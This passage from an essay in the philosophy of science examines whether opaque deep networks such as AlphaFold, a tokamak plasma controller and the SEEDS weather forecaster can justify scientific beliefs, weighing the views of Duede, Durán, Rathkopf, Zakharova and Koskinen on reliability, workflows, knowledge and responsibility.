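Duede accepts the conclusion but thinks it applies to fewer cases than philosophers suppose. The reply relies on a distinction, drawn by Hans Reichenbach in 1938 and later made famous by Karl Popper, between how someone arrived at an idea (the context of discovery) and what supports accepting it (the context of justification). Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, illustrates it with the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have pictured the ring shape of benzene after dreaming of a snake eating its tail. The dream gives no reason to accept or reject the ring structure, which chemists could test by other means. In Duede's view, a network can play the same role as the dream. It directs people's attention to a promising idea, which they then test, and the test provides the justification.

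Duede gives two cases. In the first, mathematicians studied knots, which for them are closed loops in space. They describe a knot by its invariants, numbers that stay the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from the geometry of the space around the knot, while others, such as the signature σ, come from algebra. The mathematicians suspected a connection but had no idea what it was. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants, and it was right about 78% of the time on knots it had not trained on, against 25% for guessing. They then measured which inputs had the most influence on the network's error. Three numbers stood out, and from these the mathematicians built a new quantity, the slope of a knot:

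slope(K) = Re(λ / μ)

λ and μ are two lengths from the knot's geometry, written as complex numbers, and Re takes the real part. The team guessed that the slope is close to twice the signature. A computer search found counterexamples to the first version of this guess, so they refined it into a theorem:

| 2σ(K) − slope(K) | < c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here c is a constant, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space becomes. The mathematicians proved the theorem in the ordinary way. The proof would be just as valid if the network had been right only 50% of the time, or if they had made the guess without it.

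Duede argues that measuring the influence of the inputs concerned only the inputs, which were never hidden, so it doesn't count as looking inside the network. The team could have found the same three numbers, more slowly, by training on different combinations of inputs.

In the second case, the best theory of where aftershocks occur had an AUC of 0.583, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A network that learned from past earthquakes reached 0.85, so the theory was clearly missing something. The network's risk map hardly agreed with the theory's. The researchers then went through known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists had not previously considered these quantities relevant.

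The earthquake case is less clear-cut than the knot case. Quantities that explain the network's predictions will also explain its mistakes, and no proof can show that a revised theory is correct. The theory has to be judged by how well it fits known physics and real aftershocks, and Duede says it fits both.

### AlphaFold and the controller

The reply applies to much of what laboratories do with AlphaFold. When Andrea Pauli's group used a predicted structure to propose that three sperm proteins form a complex, experiments tested the proposal, so it did not matter how AlphaFold had arrived at the structure. However, Duede himself names protein folding by deep learning as an example of outputs that scientists treat as findings. Most of the 260 million predictions in the AlphaFold Database will never be tested by experiment, and the argument applies to a biologist who relies on one of these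 untested predictions.

Mizrahi argues that scientists should use opaque systems, including AlphaFold, only for discovery, and that an idea gains no support, even partial, from having come from AlphaFold. This is hard to reconcile with Terwilliger and colleagues' finding that about 90% of AlphaFold's most confident residues lie close to their experimental positions. A confident prediction therefore does make it more likely that the residue is where AlphaFold places it. Mizrahi allows an idea's origin to count if scientists assess it as part of the justification, but excludes dreams because they are not a reliable method, and nobody has a comparable accuracy figure for them. By that standard, AlphaFold needs to be reliable, which it could be without being transparent.

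Duede's reply applies less well to the plasma controller, because nobody tests its voltages before using them, as they would test an idea. The voltages go straight to the coils 10,000 times a second, and the plasma's response is the test. After a run, opacity hardly matters for judging the result, since the instruments show whether the plasma held its shape. Before the run, though, the operators rely on the claim that this network will hold this plasma, and they can't evaluate that claim by reading the weights. Duede expects opacity to cause trouble wherever an output is the basis for a high-stakes decision. Losing a plasma on TCV wastes little more than the run, but letting the network take over is a high-stakes decision on a tokamak that a disruption could damage.

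### Can discovery and justification be kept apart?

Rathkopf objects that the contexts of discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists choose which ideas to work on partly by judging how reliable the source is. Duede mentions in a footnote that some philosophers divide discovery into having an idea and pursuing it, and pursuing it costs money. If testing one predicted complex takes six months, a laboratory confirms one about every seven months when nine in ten predictions are right, but only one every five years when one in ten is right. The laboratory would like to know which rate to expect before it starts, so it has to judge the network's reliability before testing the prediction itself. Rathkopf notes that AlphaFold's developers, who faced a similar question, had theoretical grounds for expecting it to work even before they had validated it on a large scale.

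AlphaFold also blurs the line between producing a hypothesis and justifying it. In a computer search for drugs, researchers use a predicted pocket to help choose which compounds to test. They never test the rest, so no experiment checks the network's output for those compounds. Duede wants scientists to justify a hypothesis by means distinct from those that produced it. The knot theorem fully meets this condition, but molecular replacement meets it only partly, because the map that tests the prediction also depends on it.

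This doesn't refute Duede, who grants that the outputs need some preliminary appraisal and thinks a good record on test data is enough. But it means an opaque system's reliability matters even in the context of discovery, and Duede's reply leaves open how to establish that reliability.

### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is an attempt to fill this gap. It derives from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good, while a good cup from a bad machine was luck. Durán and Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations:

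if S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable simulation, then S is justified in believing p

Here S is a researcher and p is a statement about the simulation's results. Under this theory, the researcher does not have to follow the calculation, and the reasons for believing p can lie outside the program. Goldman did not require people to know that their methods are reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect scientists to have grounds for trusting the procedures used to show that a simulation is reliable. Those grounds need support in turn, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

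They list four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** To verify a simulation is to check that it solves its equations correctly, and to validate it is to compare its results with measurements. For the tokamak simulator FGE, these would mean checking its solutions of the Grad–Shafranov equation and comparing them with real plasmas on TCV.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing. One group compared a simulation of individual Italians during an epidemic with another that treated whole populations as its units. If such models agree, the result probably does not come from a quirk of one of them.
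- **A history of successful and failed implementations.**
- **Expert knowledge**, which is weak by itself because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three kinds of "reliability indicator". One is technical performance, such as accuracy on test data. Another is the scientific knowledge that developers build into a system. The last is scrutiny by a community, through debate, replication and further experiments. Applied to AlphaFold and the plasma controller, the scheme looks like this:

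| Indicator | AlphaFold | Plasma controller |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | CASP scores, calibration of pLDDT | Errors in current and shape on TCV |
| Built-in knowledge | Related sequences, comparisons in triangles, rigid backbones | Grad–Shafranov equation, circuit laws, known faults in the power supplies |
| Scrutiny by a community | CASP's assessors, tests against X-ray data by outside groups | Learned controllers that other teams built for other tokamaks |

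Durán uses an example to show why good performance is not enough reason to trust what a network's output seems to mean. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs. Some showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted, and the others showed people without convictions. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained again, accuracy fell to 48%, so the first result reflected a real difference between the two sets of photographs, not just memorisation. But Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of this network, because it has no connection with anything that psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about crime.

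### When a good record is not enough

Duede calls resting a result on past success alone "brute inductivism". If a system has been right 100 times out of 100, its failure rate is probably below 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time would get through 100 cases without a failure only about once in 20 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate applies to the next case only if that case comes from the same population as the first 100. Škrinjar and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 did worse at placing ligands in complexes unlike its training data, so its record does not carry over to those complexes.

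Durán answers that reliability means a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a tally of past results. That seems the right thing to want, but the definition doesn't establish whether a particular system has this tendency or how far the range extends, so scientists have to rely heavily on the other two kinds of indicator.

Humphreys raised the further problem of errors that are too rare to change the statistics but too serious to ignore, and held that one such error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses this problem using the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Part of its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4. The software converted a number for the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that holds nothing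 larger than 32,767, and on Ariane 5's different flight path the number was too large.

Durán replies that people often need only suspend their trust. A face recognition program may fail when everybody wears a mask, and work again when the masks come off. Durán also proposes running a program again under similar conditions to tell bad luck from a real fault. If the same serious error comes back, chance is a poor explanation. That test is less useful here. The controller on TCV always returns the same voltages for the same inputs, so any error will recur with those inputs, whether it reflects a general weakness or one unusual combination of measurements. AlphaFold 3 can also return the same wrong structure from different random seeds.

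Another of Durán's examples is more troubling. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a patient because prescriptions for the patient's pets were in the owner's name. Durán proposes that doctors check such cases against the medical history and overrule the program. That would have caught this error, but it depends on someone suspecting that the program is wrong, and nobody had anticipated that pets' prescriptions could affect a patient's score.

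This is close to what Alvarado (2024) calls error-related opacity in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. As Rathkopf presents the objection, scientists using a model in rigorous work need to know how and why it fails. With a deep network they generally can't, because nobody can trace an error to a particular step in the calculation. A tokamak operator faces the same problem when a network replaces the PID loops, because there is no longer a gain to adjust. It seems that reliabilists must then either look inside the network after all or admit that their indicators are too weak for rigorous science.

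### Judging the workflow instead of the model

Rathkopf thinks the choice is false because it assumes that people have to judge the model in isolation. Scientists actually rely on a workflow in which other steps filter or qualify the model's outputs before anybody draws a conclusion. To build one, researchers need to know the conditions under which errors occur, and enough about the subject to recognise them, but not which calculation caused an error. AlphaFold 3's ranking of candidate structures filters its outputs in this sense, and its pLDDT confidence scores qualify them.

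Rathkopf's other example is SEEDS, a weather forecasting system. Its diffusion network takes a few forecasts from a conventional physical model and generates many more, typically 512 maps of possible weather. Any one map may be physically impossible. For instance, warm air is lighter than cold air, so a layer of it must be thicker to produce the same drop in pressure, but a map can show temperatures and heights that break this rule. There are too many such rules to check them all, and the developers concede that they cannot exclude these errors. But each map has little effect on the forecast. If five of the 512 were impossible and all wrongly showed rain, they would raise the forecast chance of rain by less than one percentage point. An error shared by many maps could still distort the forecast, so the developers also compared the forecast probabilities with weather records that they had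 held back.

The filters have to draw on knowledge of the subject. One group removed 95% of hallucinations from small test models by discarding outputs that differed too much from the training data, but in research, as Rathkopf points out, such an output may also be a discovery. Telling a discovery from a hallucination takes independent knowledge of proteins or the atmosphere, and where a field lacks that knowledge, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow.

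Rathkopf's account answers Alvarado only to the extent that people can tell when the model is wrong. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores come from another opaque network, but Rathkopf accepts them because the developers tested them on independent data. Those tests did not cover the altered binding pockets that Masters and colleagues used. AlphaFold 3 was often confident and wrong on these pockets, and its filters could not catch an error that their designers had not looked for.

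The search for new materials shows another gap. Chemists had long known about disordered crystals, but neither GNoME's calculations nor the A-Lab's software properly accounted for them.

### The plasma controller as a workflow

Rathkopf does not discuss plasma control, but it is a useful test of the account because the network outputs an action, not a description.

Rathkopf distinguishes between preventing errors and flagging them once they occur, and Degrave and colleagues did a great deal to prevent them. In training, they penalized the network for entering poorly simulated regions or exceeding the coils' limits. These penalties relied on independent knowledge, since physicists knew where their equations break down and engineers knew the equipment. They made the network unlikely to steer the plasma into the bad regions, but nothing in its weights guarantees that the real plasma will stay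 where the simulated one did.

Flagging unreliable outputs is harder in plasma control than in protein structure prediction. A biologist can safely set aside a low-confidence structure, but an unstable plasma needs constant correction, so a filter that rejects a controller's voltage has to supply another one at once. This makes a backup controller, which Degrave and colleagues recommend for tokamaks that could not withstand a disruption, an essential part of the workflow.

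A filter can even cause a failure. In the DIII-D shot that disrupted at the lowest risk threshold, the operators' minimum for beam power blocked a command from the learned controller that was meant to avoid tearing. The limit and the command were both sensible, but they failed together because the controller's training had not included the limit. Nobody could have found the fault by examining either part alone, so this case supports Rathkopf's view that people should judge the whole workflow, perhaps more strongly than AlphaFold and SEEDS do.

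DIII-D also provides some evidence against Alvarado. When strong heating pushed the plasma's edge towards the wall, Subbotin and colleagues used plasma physics to trace the problem to the pressure, then changed the training. They did not search the network's weights for the cause.

Explanations of that kind depend on how well physicists understand the plasma, and they understand very well the balance of forces that sets its outline. For tearing, Seo and colleagues had to rely on a second network's estimate of the risk, and any error in that estimate would distort the controller's actions. On Rathkopf's account, a reliable workflow should be harder to build for tearing than for the outline. There have been too few shots so far to show whether this is true.

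## Can a prediction nobody has tested be scientific knowledge?

A good workflow can make it reasonable to rely on an opaque network, but it can be reasonable to rely on something without knowing that it is true. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain does not know that it will rain. Biologists routinely use predicted structures from the AlphaFold Database, most of which nobody has checked by experiment. They may know the shapes of those proteins, or they may only be acting reasonably on predictions they do not know to be true.

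Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that look plausible separately but cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows, in an appropriate way, from theories, laws or mechanisms that are scientific knowledge too.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which means that no human knows it and no human has any way of reaching it.

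An untested structure can be scientific knowledge only if it follows from a principle that science knows. Scientists have no general theory that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, so the only candidate is whatever principle was encoded in AlphaFold's weights during training. If no human can access that principle, neither it nor the structure can be scientific knowledge. Zakharova avoids this conclusion by accepting that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque.

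### The case for each claim

Zakharova argues that AlphaFold can produce knowledge, noting that scientists take structures from its database and build on them. If they have good reason to treat the database as an authority, its contents should count as knowledge. Scientists have known things before testing them in the past. In 1846 astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must exist, and observers then found Neptune where the calculation had put it.

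Neptune's discovery gives only limited support for treating an untested prediction as knowledge. Urbain Le Verrier's calculation led observers to Neptune, and he later used the same theory and much the same reasoning to propose another unseen planet, Vulcan, as the cause of an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Only observation showed that Neptune was real and Vulcan was not. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the irregularity in 1915.

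Zakharova also suggests that confirmation might happen inside the network, because AlphaFold repeatedly revises its structure, much as a scientist updates a belief. But these revisions use no measurements of the protein, and the case of RfaH suggests that they can pull a structure towards one the network has memorised.

The demand for a known principle applies to predictions about single cases. Doctors can know that paracetamol lowers fever without knowing exactly how, because this is a generalisation. Scientists know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. Zakharova contrasts this prediction with those of a "science guru" who has a good record of predicting discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize. Nobody would call the guru's predictions scientific knowledge.

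Black holes are Zakharova's main example of knowledge gained from theory before observation. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that their existence follows from general relativity, and the first image of one came only in 2019. This shows that a strong theory can justify great confidence. But astronomers had other evidence before the image, including the orbits of stars near the centre of our galaxy, so it is hard to say when the theory alone was enough.

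The case against opaque knowledge is a thought experiment in which a sealed black box falls from the sky. It would be absurd to add its contents to scientific knowledge while nobody can open it.

### The lottery comparison

AlphaFold's defenders could argue that its known success rate supports each untested prediction. Zakharova compares this to a lottery. If one ticket in a million wins, a given ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, yet its owner does not know that it will lose. If that is right, a high success rate is not sufficient for knowledge, and AlphaFold's success rate is much lower than the ticket owner's. Even the residues it predicts with the highest confidence are within 2 Å of their experimental positions only about 90% of the time.

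The comparison overlooks a difference in the evidence. The ticket owner has only the odds, which are the same for every ticket, including the winning one. AlphaFold's output depends on the individual protein, since it generally returns different structures for unrelated proteins.

This defence is weaker where the program's output no longer depends on the facts of the case. When researchers disrupted binding pockets, for example, AlphaFold 3 often still placed molecules in them. Someone who relies on such a prediction is closer to the ticket owner, because the program would probably have placed the molecule there whether or not it still binds.

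Whether a prediction counts as knowledge also depends on which statement a biologist is supposed to know. In Zakharova's version, it is that the structure of a particular protein is XYZ. At the error rate that Terwilliger and colleagues measured, a chain of 300 residues, all with a pLDDT above 90, would on average have about 30 residues more than 2 Å out of place. So the statement that every residue is within 2 Å of its predicted position is very probably false, and nobody can know something false. But the chain very probably does have roughly the predicted fold, so that statement is a much better candidate for knowledge.

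The stakes may matter as well. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts. By the same reasoning, a predicted structure might be good enough for assigning a protein to a family but not for deciding which drug to test in patients.

### Has AlphaFold grasped a principle?

Zakharova's solution works only if AlphaFold's weights contain a principle of protein folding. Zakharova assumes this for the sake of argument and leaves open whether the network has found the real principle or only useful shortcuts. The answer affects the conclusion, because shortcuts that fail in known cases are poor candidates for scientific knowledge.

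AlphaFold's accuracy on new folds suggests that it has learned something general, but this is more plausibly a rule for predicting a shape from an alignment of related sequences than a principle of folding. Zakharova, following Christian Anfinsen, describes a protein's natural structure as the one that is thermodynamically stable. A principle of folding ought therefore to identify the more stable of two folds, and AlphaFold did no better than chance at this.

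People already know part of that rule, including the covariation that AlphaFold exploits. Zakharova borrows an example from the philosopher John Norton that shows why this matters. Chemists who prepare a new salt can predict the shape of its crystals from facts about that kind of substance, without a universal theory of crystals. Known facts about protein families may similarly support a prediction, at least for proteins with many relatives. But nobody can derive the atoms' positions from those facts, so they support the predicted fold better than the details.

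There may also be no compact principle to find. Zakharova argues that there must be one, because a protein's sequence contains the information that determines its shape and physical forces do the folding. But physical laws also determine the weather, and nobody has a short rule for that. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that folding cannot be reduced to a much simpler description. It credits AlphaFold 2 with some understanding of protein biochemistry, using a theory that equates understanding with having a good model of how things depend on one another. It adds that whether this helps people understand folding is a separate question.

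Finally, "strongly opaque" means that humans have no way of reaching the principle, and nobody has shown this for AlphaFold. Its weights are public, and researchers have begun to extract interpretable features from a similar program, ESMFold. If such work uncovers the principle, Zakharova's claim about strong opacity will not apply to AlphaFold.

### Do scientists take predictions at face value?

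Zakharova writes that most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value, and that any later experiments are not meant to confirm them. In one drug project, software designed molecules to fit a predicted structure, and chemists tested the molecules without first measuring the protein's structure. *Scientific slop* partly supports this account. It says that by 2025 AlphaFold had become infrastructure, built into laboratory routines and graduate teaching, and that scientists "valued the result, not the process".

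Structural biologists are much more cautious. Hill and Stein asked them in a survey whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical article by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, reports that 29% said never, 42% said usually not, and only 6% said always or most of the time.

Their behaviour is less clear-cut. The number of new experimental structures has held steady, although solving one can cost $100,000 or more. But Hill and Stein also cite Qian (2026), who finds that within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists turn away from the ones AlphaFold predicts very well. Some biologists apparently treat the prediction as good enough for these proteins.

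The survey covers specialists, a small minority of the people who use protein structures, so Zakharova may be right about most users. But using a structure doesn't by itself show that someone regards it as knowledge. A chemist who thinks a predicted pocket has a 60% chance of being right may design the same molecules as one who is certain of it, because testing a few molecules is cheaper than measuring the protein.

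Zakharova argues that calling predictions only "quasi-knowledge" makes no difference if scientists treat predicted and experimental structures the same way in practice. But scientists treat them differently in some important respects. The PDB and CASP keep the two separate, and when a prediction conflicts with an experimental structure, researchers go back to the laboratory data to resolve the conflict.

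### Knowledge that nobody has

To explain how science could know something that no human can reach, Zakharova draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, for whom scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. A reviewed textbook in a library contains scientific knowledge even at a time when nobody has its contents in mind. Zakharova takes three conditions from Bird's account:

- The candidate for knowledge has the form of a statement.
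- Some mechanism makes it more likely that such statements are true.
- Other people or institutions can use it, for example in further research.

Bird still holds that knowledge serves its social function mainly through human access to it. Zakharova goes further and treats that access as incidental. On this view, a paper written by one machine, reviewed by another and built on by later research would contain knowledge even if no human had ever read it.

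AlphaFold's structures meet Bird's conditions fairly well. Each amounts to a statement about a protein, outside groups have measured how often such statements are right, and laboratories use them. The hidden principle meets the conditions much less well. Nobody can write it down, and Zakharova says only that it could "arguably" take the form of a statement. Scientists can check it only through the structures, and they use the structures rather than the principle itself. On Bird's account, then, the structures seem to count as knowledge in their own right. If so, untested predictions don't need a known principle behind them to be knowledge, and the question of opaque knowledge doesn't arise.

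Zakharova considers a similar proposal, in which a sceptic could relax the requirement so that a prediction also counts as knowledge if it comes from enough data by a method that filters out errors. This would count AlphaFold's predictions as knowledge but not those of the guru, whose methods are unknown. Zakharova objects that the proposal only repeats what everyone in the debate already accepts, that AlphaFold is reliable, and that it leaves a known prediction resting on an unknown principle.

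That answer assumes that a known prediction has to rest on a known principle, which is what the sceptic denies. It also fits badly with Zakharova's own solution, which justifies the hidden principle by the reliability of the system and its place in science. If these are enough to make a principle that nobody can state count as knowledge, it is hard to see why they are not enough for a publicly available structure. Duede's objection to relying on past success alone is stronger, but it does not rule out combining past success with other support, such as known facts about protein families.

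### Hypotheses, evidence and simulations

Other writers avoid the trilemma by denying that untested structures are knowledge. Terwilliger and colleagues call them hypotheses. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti, whose work Zakharova cites, proposed in 2020 that machine learning generates a space of plausible hypotheses. Zakharova objects that each protein's structure is what researchers on the protein problem wanted to know, so it can't be merely a starting point. But a detective wants to know who committed a murder, and a hypothesis about who did it still needs evidence.

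The word "hypothesis" is too broad, because it applies equally to a floppy region with a pLDDT of 40 and a compact domain with a pLDDT of 95, though the domain is far more likely to be right. Terwilliger and colleagues address this by advising users to take the confidence scores into account.

Rowbottom, Curtis-Trudel and Peden (2023), in *Evidence, computation and AI*, consider evidence rather than knowledge, and use AlphaFold 2 to examine the idea that scientific evidence can go beyond anything scientists have thought about or could ever think about. This matters in practice because the database holds 260 million predictions, and looking at each for one second would take more than eight years without a break. If structures that nobody has looked at count as evidence, a theory about how a family of enzymes evolved could have more or less support than any biologist realises.

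This position is easier to defend than Zakharova's, because a predicted structure that is only probably right can still raise or lower the probability of a theory. It would lose this advantage if, as Timothy Williamson argues, a person's evidence consists of what the person knows, because we would then have to decide whether untested structures are knowledge before using them as evidence.

Galli (2023), in *Structure Representation of Deep-Learning Models*, classes AlphaFold's structures as simulation models, which a computational procedure produces from given data to predict how something is or would be. Galli disagrees with Tarja Knuuttila, who holds that a model can provide knowledge without representing anything real. For example, synthetic biologists explore what is possible by modelling genetic circuits that no organism contains. Galli replies that a model gives access to its target,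 real or merely possible, only through a representational relation that researchers have established between the two.

Galli's condition concerns the relation between a predicted structure and its protein rather than the inside of the network. Biologists also focus on this relation, but nobody has compared the two for an untested protein, so researchers can only infer from AlphaFold's results on other proteins that the relation holds. Calling AlphaFold a "simulation" can also mislead, because it does not imitate the process of folding. Zakharova distinguishes it from older simulations for the related reason that their programmers start from a theory of what they are simulating, whereas no general theory of folding exists.

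### Who answers for a wrong structure?

Scientists also know many things only because they trust other people. A geneticist on a research team, for example, may have to accept a colleague's crystallography without being able to check it. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque networks don't fit into this arrangement. Koskinen follows a tradition that distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber relies on a rope, whereas scientists trust their colleagues and can hold them responsible for betraying that trust by faking data.

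Instruments have not been a problem for this view because somebody understands them. A biologist who can't explain how a microscope works can trust the people who can. Koskinen argues that nobody understands a deep network in this way, because even its developers cannot fully grasp how it reaches its results. Scientists depend on the network as they would on a colleague, but nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.

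Some philosophers would treat a scientist and an instrument as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for the whole. Koskinen doubts that this works, since scientists normally let a tool become second nature only after they, or people they trust, have understood it. Koskinen also answers the objection that human minds are opaque too. Scientists have to justify their claims publicly, so the claims rest on reasons others can examine rather than on whatever happened in the scientists' brains. A network's output may come with no such justification.

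Koskinen accepts Duede's point that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests ideas for people to test, so Koskinen's argument applies mainly to structures that people use without testing. The molecular scientist John Trant gives a similar reason for not using AlphaFold to generate structures at all. Trant wants a "chain of custody of why" from the data to the conclusion, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project.

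*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Ortmann thinks scientists can depend on an opaque system that nobody understands, provided that trustworthy researchers have compellingly shown it to be reliable in the context in question. Responsibility then falls on the people who tested AlphaFold, such as CASP's assessors. Trusting them makes sense in a way that trusting a network does not, because they could have been careless or dishonest.

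This is a good description of why biologists believe AlphaFold's general record. That record supports belief in a single structure only as far as the tests covered similar cases. CASP's assessors can vouch for accuracy on proteins like their targets, but not on regions that take a fixed shape only when they bind something, or on drugs unlike those in the PDB. Scorzato (2024) also questions the tests themselves, arguing that the reliability of deep networks is harder to estimate because they depend on far more complex assumptions than ordinary scientific models do.

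If a confident prediction puts a pocket in the wrong place and a laboratory loses six months as a result, the developers can justify the calibration of the confidence score and outside testers can justify their error rates, but nobody can explain why this pocket was wrong. If the pocket had come from a crystal structure, the laboratory could have examined the diffraction data and asked the depositors about their choices. Ortmann is right that biologists can depend on AlphaFold without an explanation of such errors, but Koskinen is also right that the explanation is missing, which makes it harder to tell which other predictions share the fault.

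Koskinen's paper also led to an exchange with Peters, who argued that people can take full responsibility for a system without fully understanding it, and that requiring full understanding could even let developers escape responsibility for their products. Koskinen replied in 2024 that there was still no satisfactory account. Peters answered that all empirical science carries a risk of error, including research done without AI.

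Peters's point about developers fits AlphaFold well. For example, people at DeepMind decided to leave viral proteins out of the original database, and they can answer for that decision. In practice, they also have to remain reachable, and DeepMind has since dissolved the team.

### Voltages and forecasts

The plasma controller on TCV falls outside the trilemma because its outputs are voltages, and Bird's conditions apply only to statements. Its operators do make statements about it, for instance that it will hold a particular plasma tomorrow. Such a statement rests partly on the Grad–Shafranov equation and the circuit laws, which physicists know, and they can run the network in a simulator that uses them before trying it on the machine. The untested statement therefore has the kind of known theory behind it that Zakharova asks for, within the limits of what the simulator includes.

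The DIII-D experiments on tearing are closer to AlphaFold, because the controller there acted on another network's forecast. A forecast such as "the risk 25 milliseconds from now is 0.6" is a statement that came from an opaque network, not from known laws. When the controller avoids a danger that the network has forecast, nobody sees whether the plasma would have torn, so the experiment leaves that forecast untested. Past shots do provide a check on the network's general accuracy.

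Koskinen's question about responsibility applies to both machines. If a learned controller caused a damaging disruption, the engineers probably could not explain why the network issued those commands, but they could answer for letting it take over, for the limits they set and for whether a backup controller was ready.
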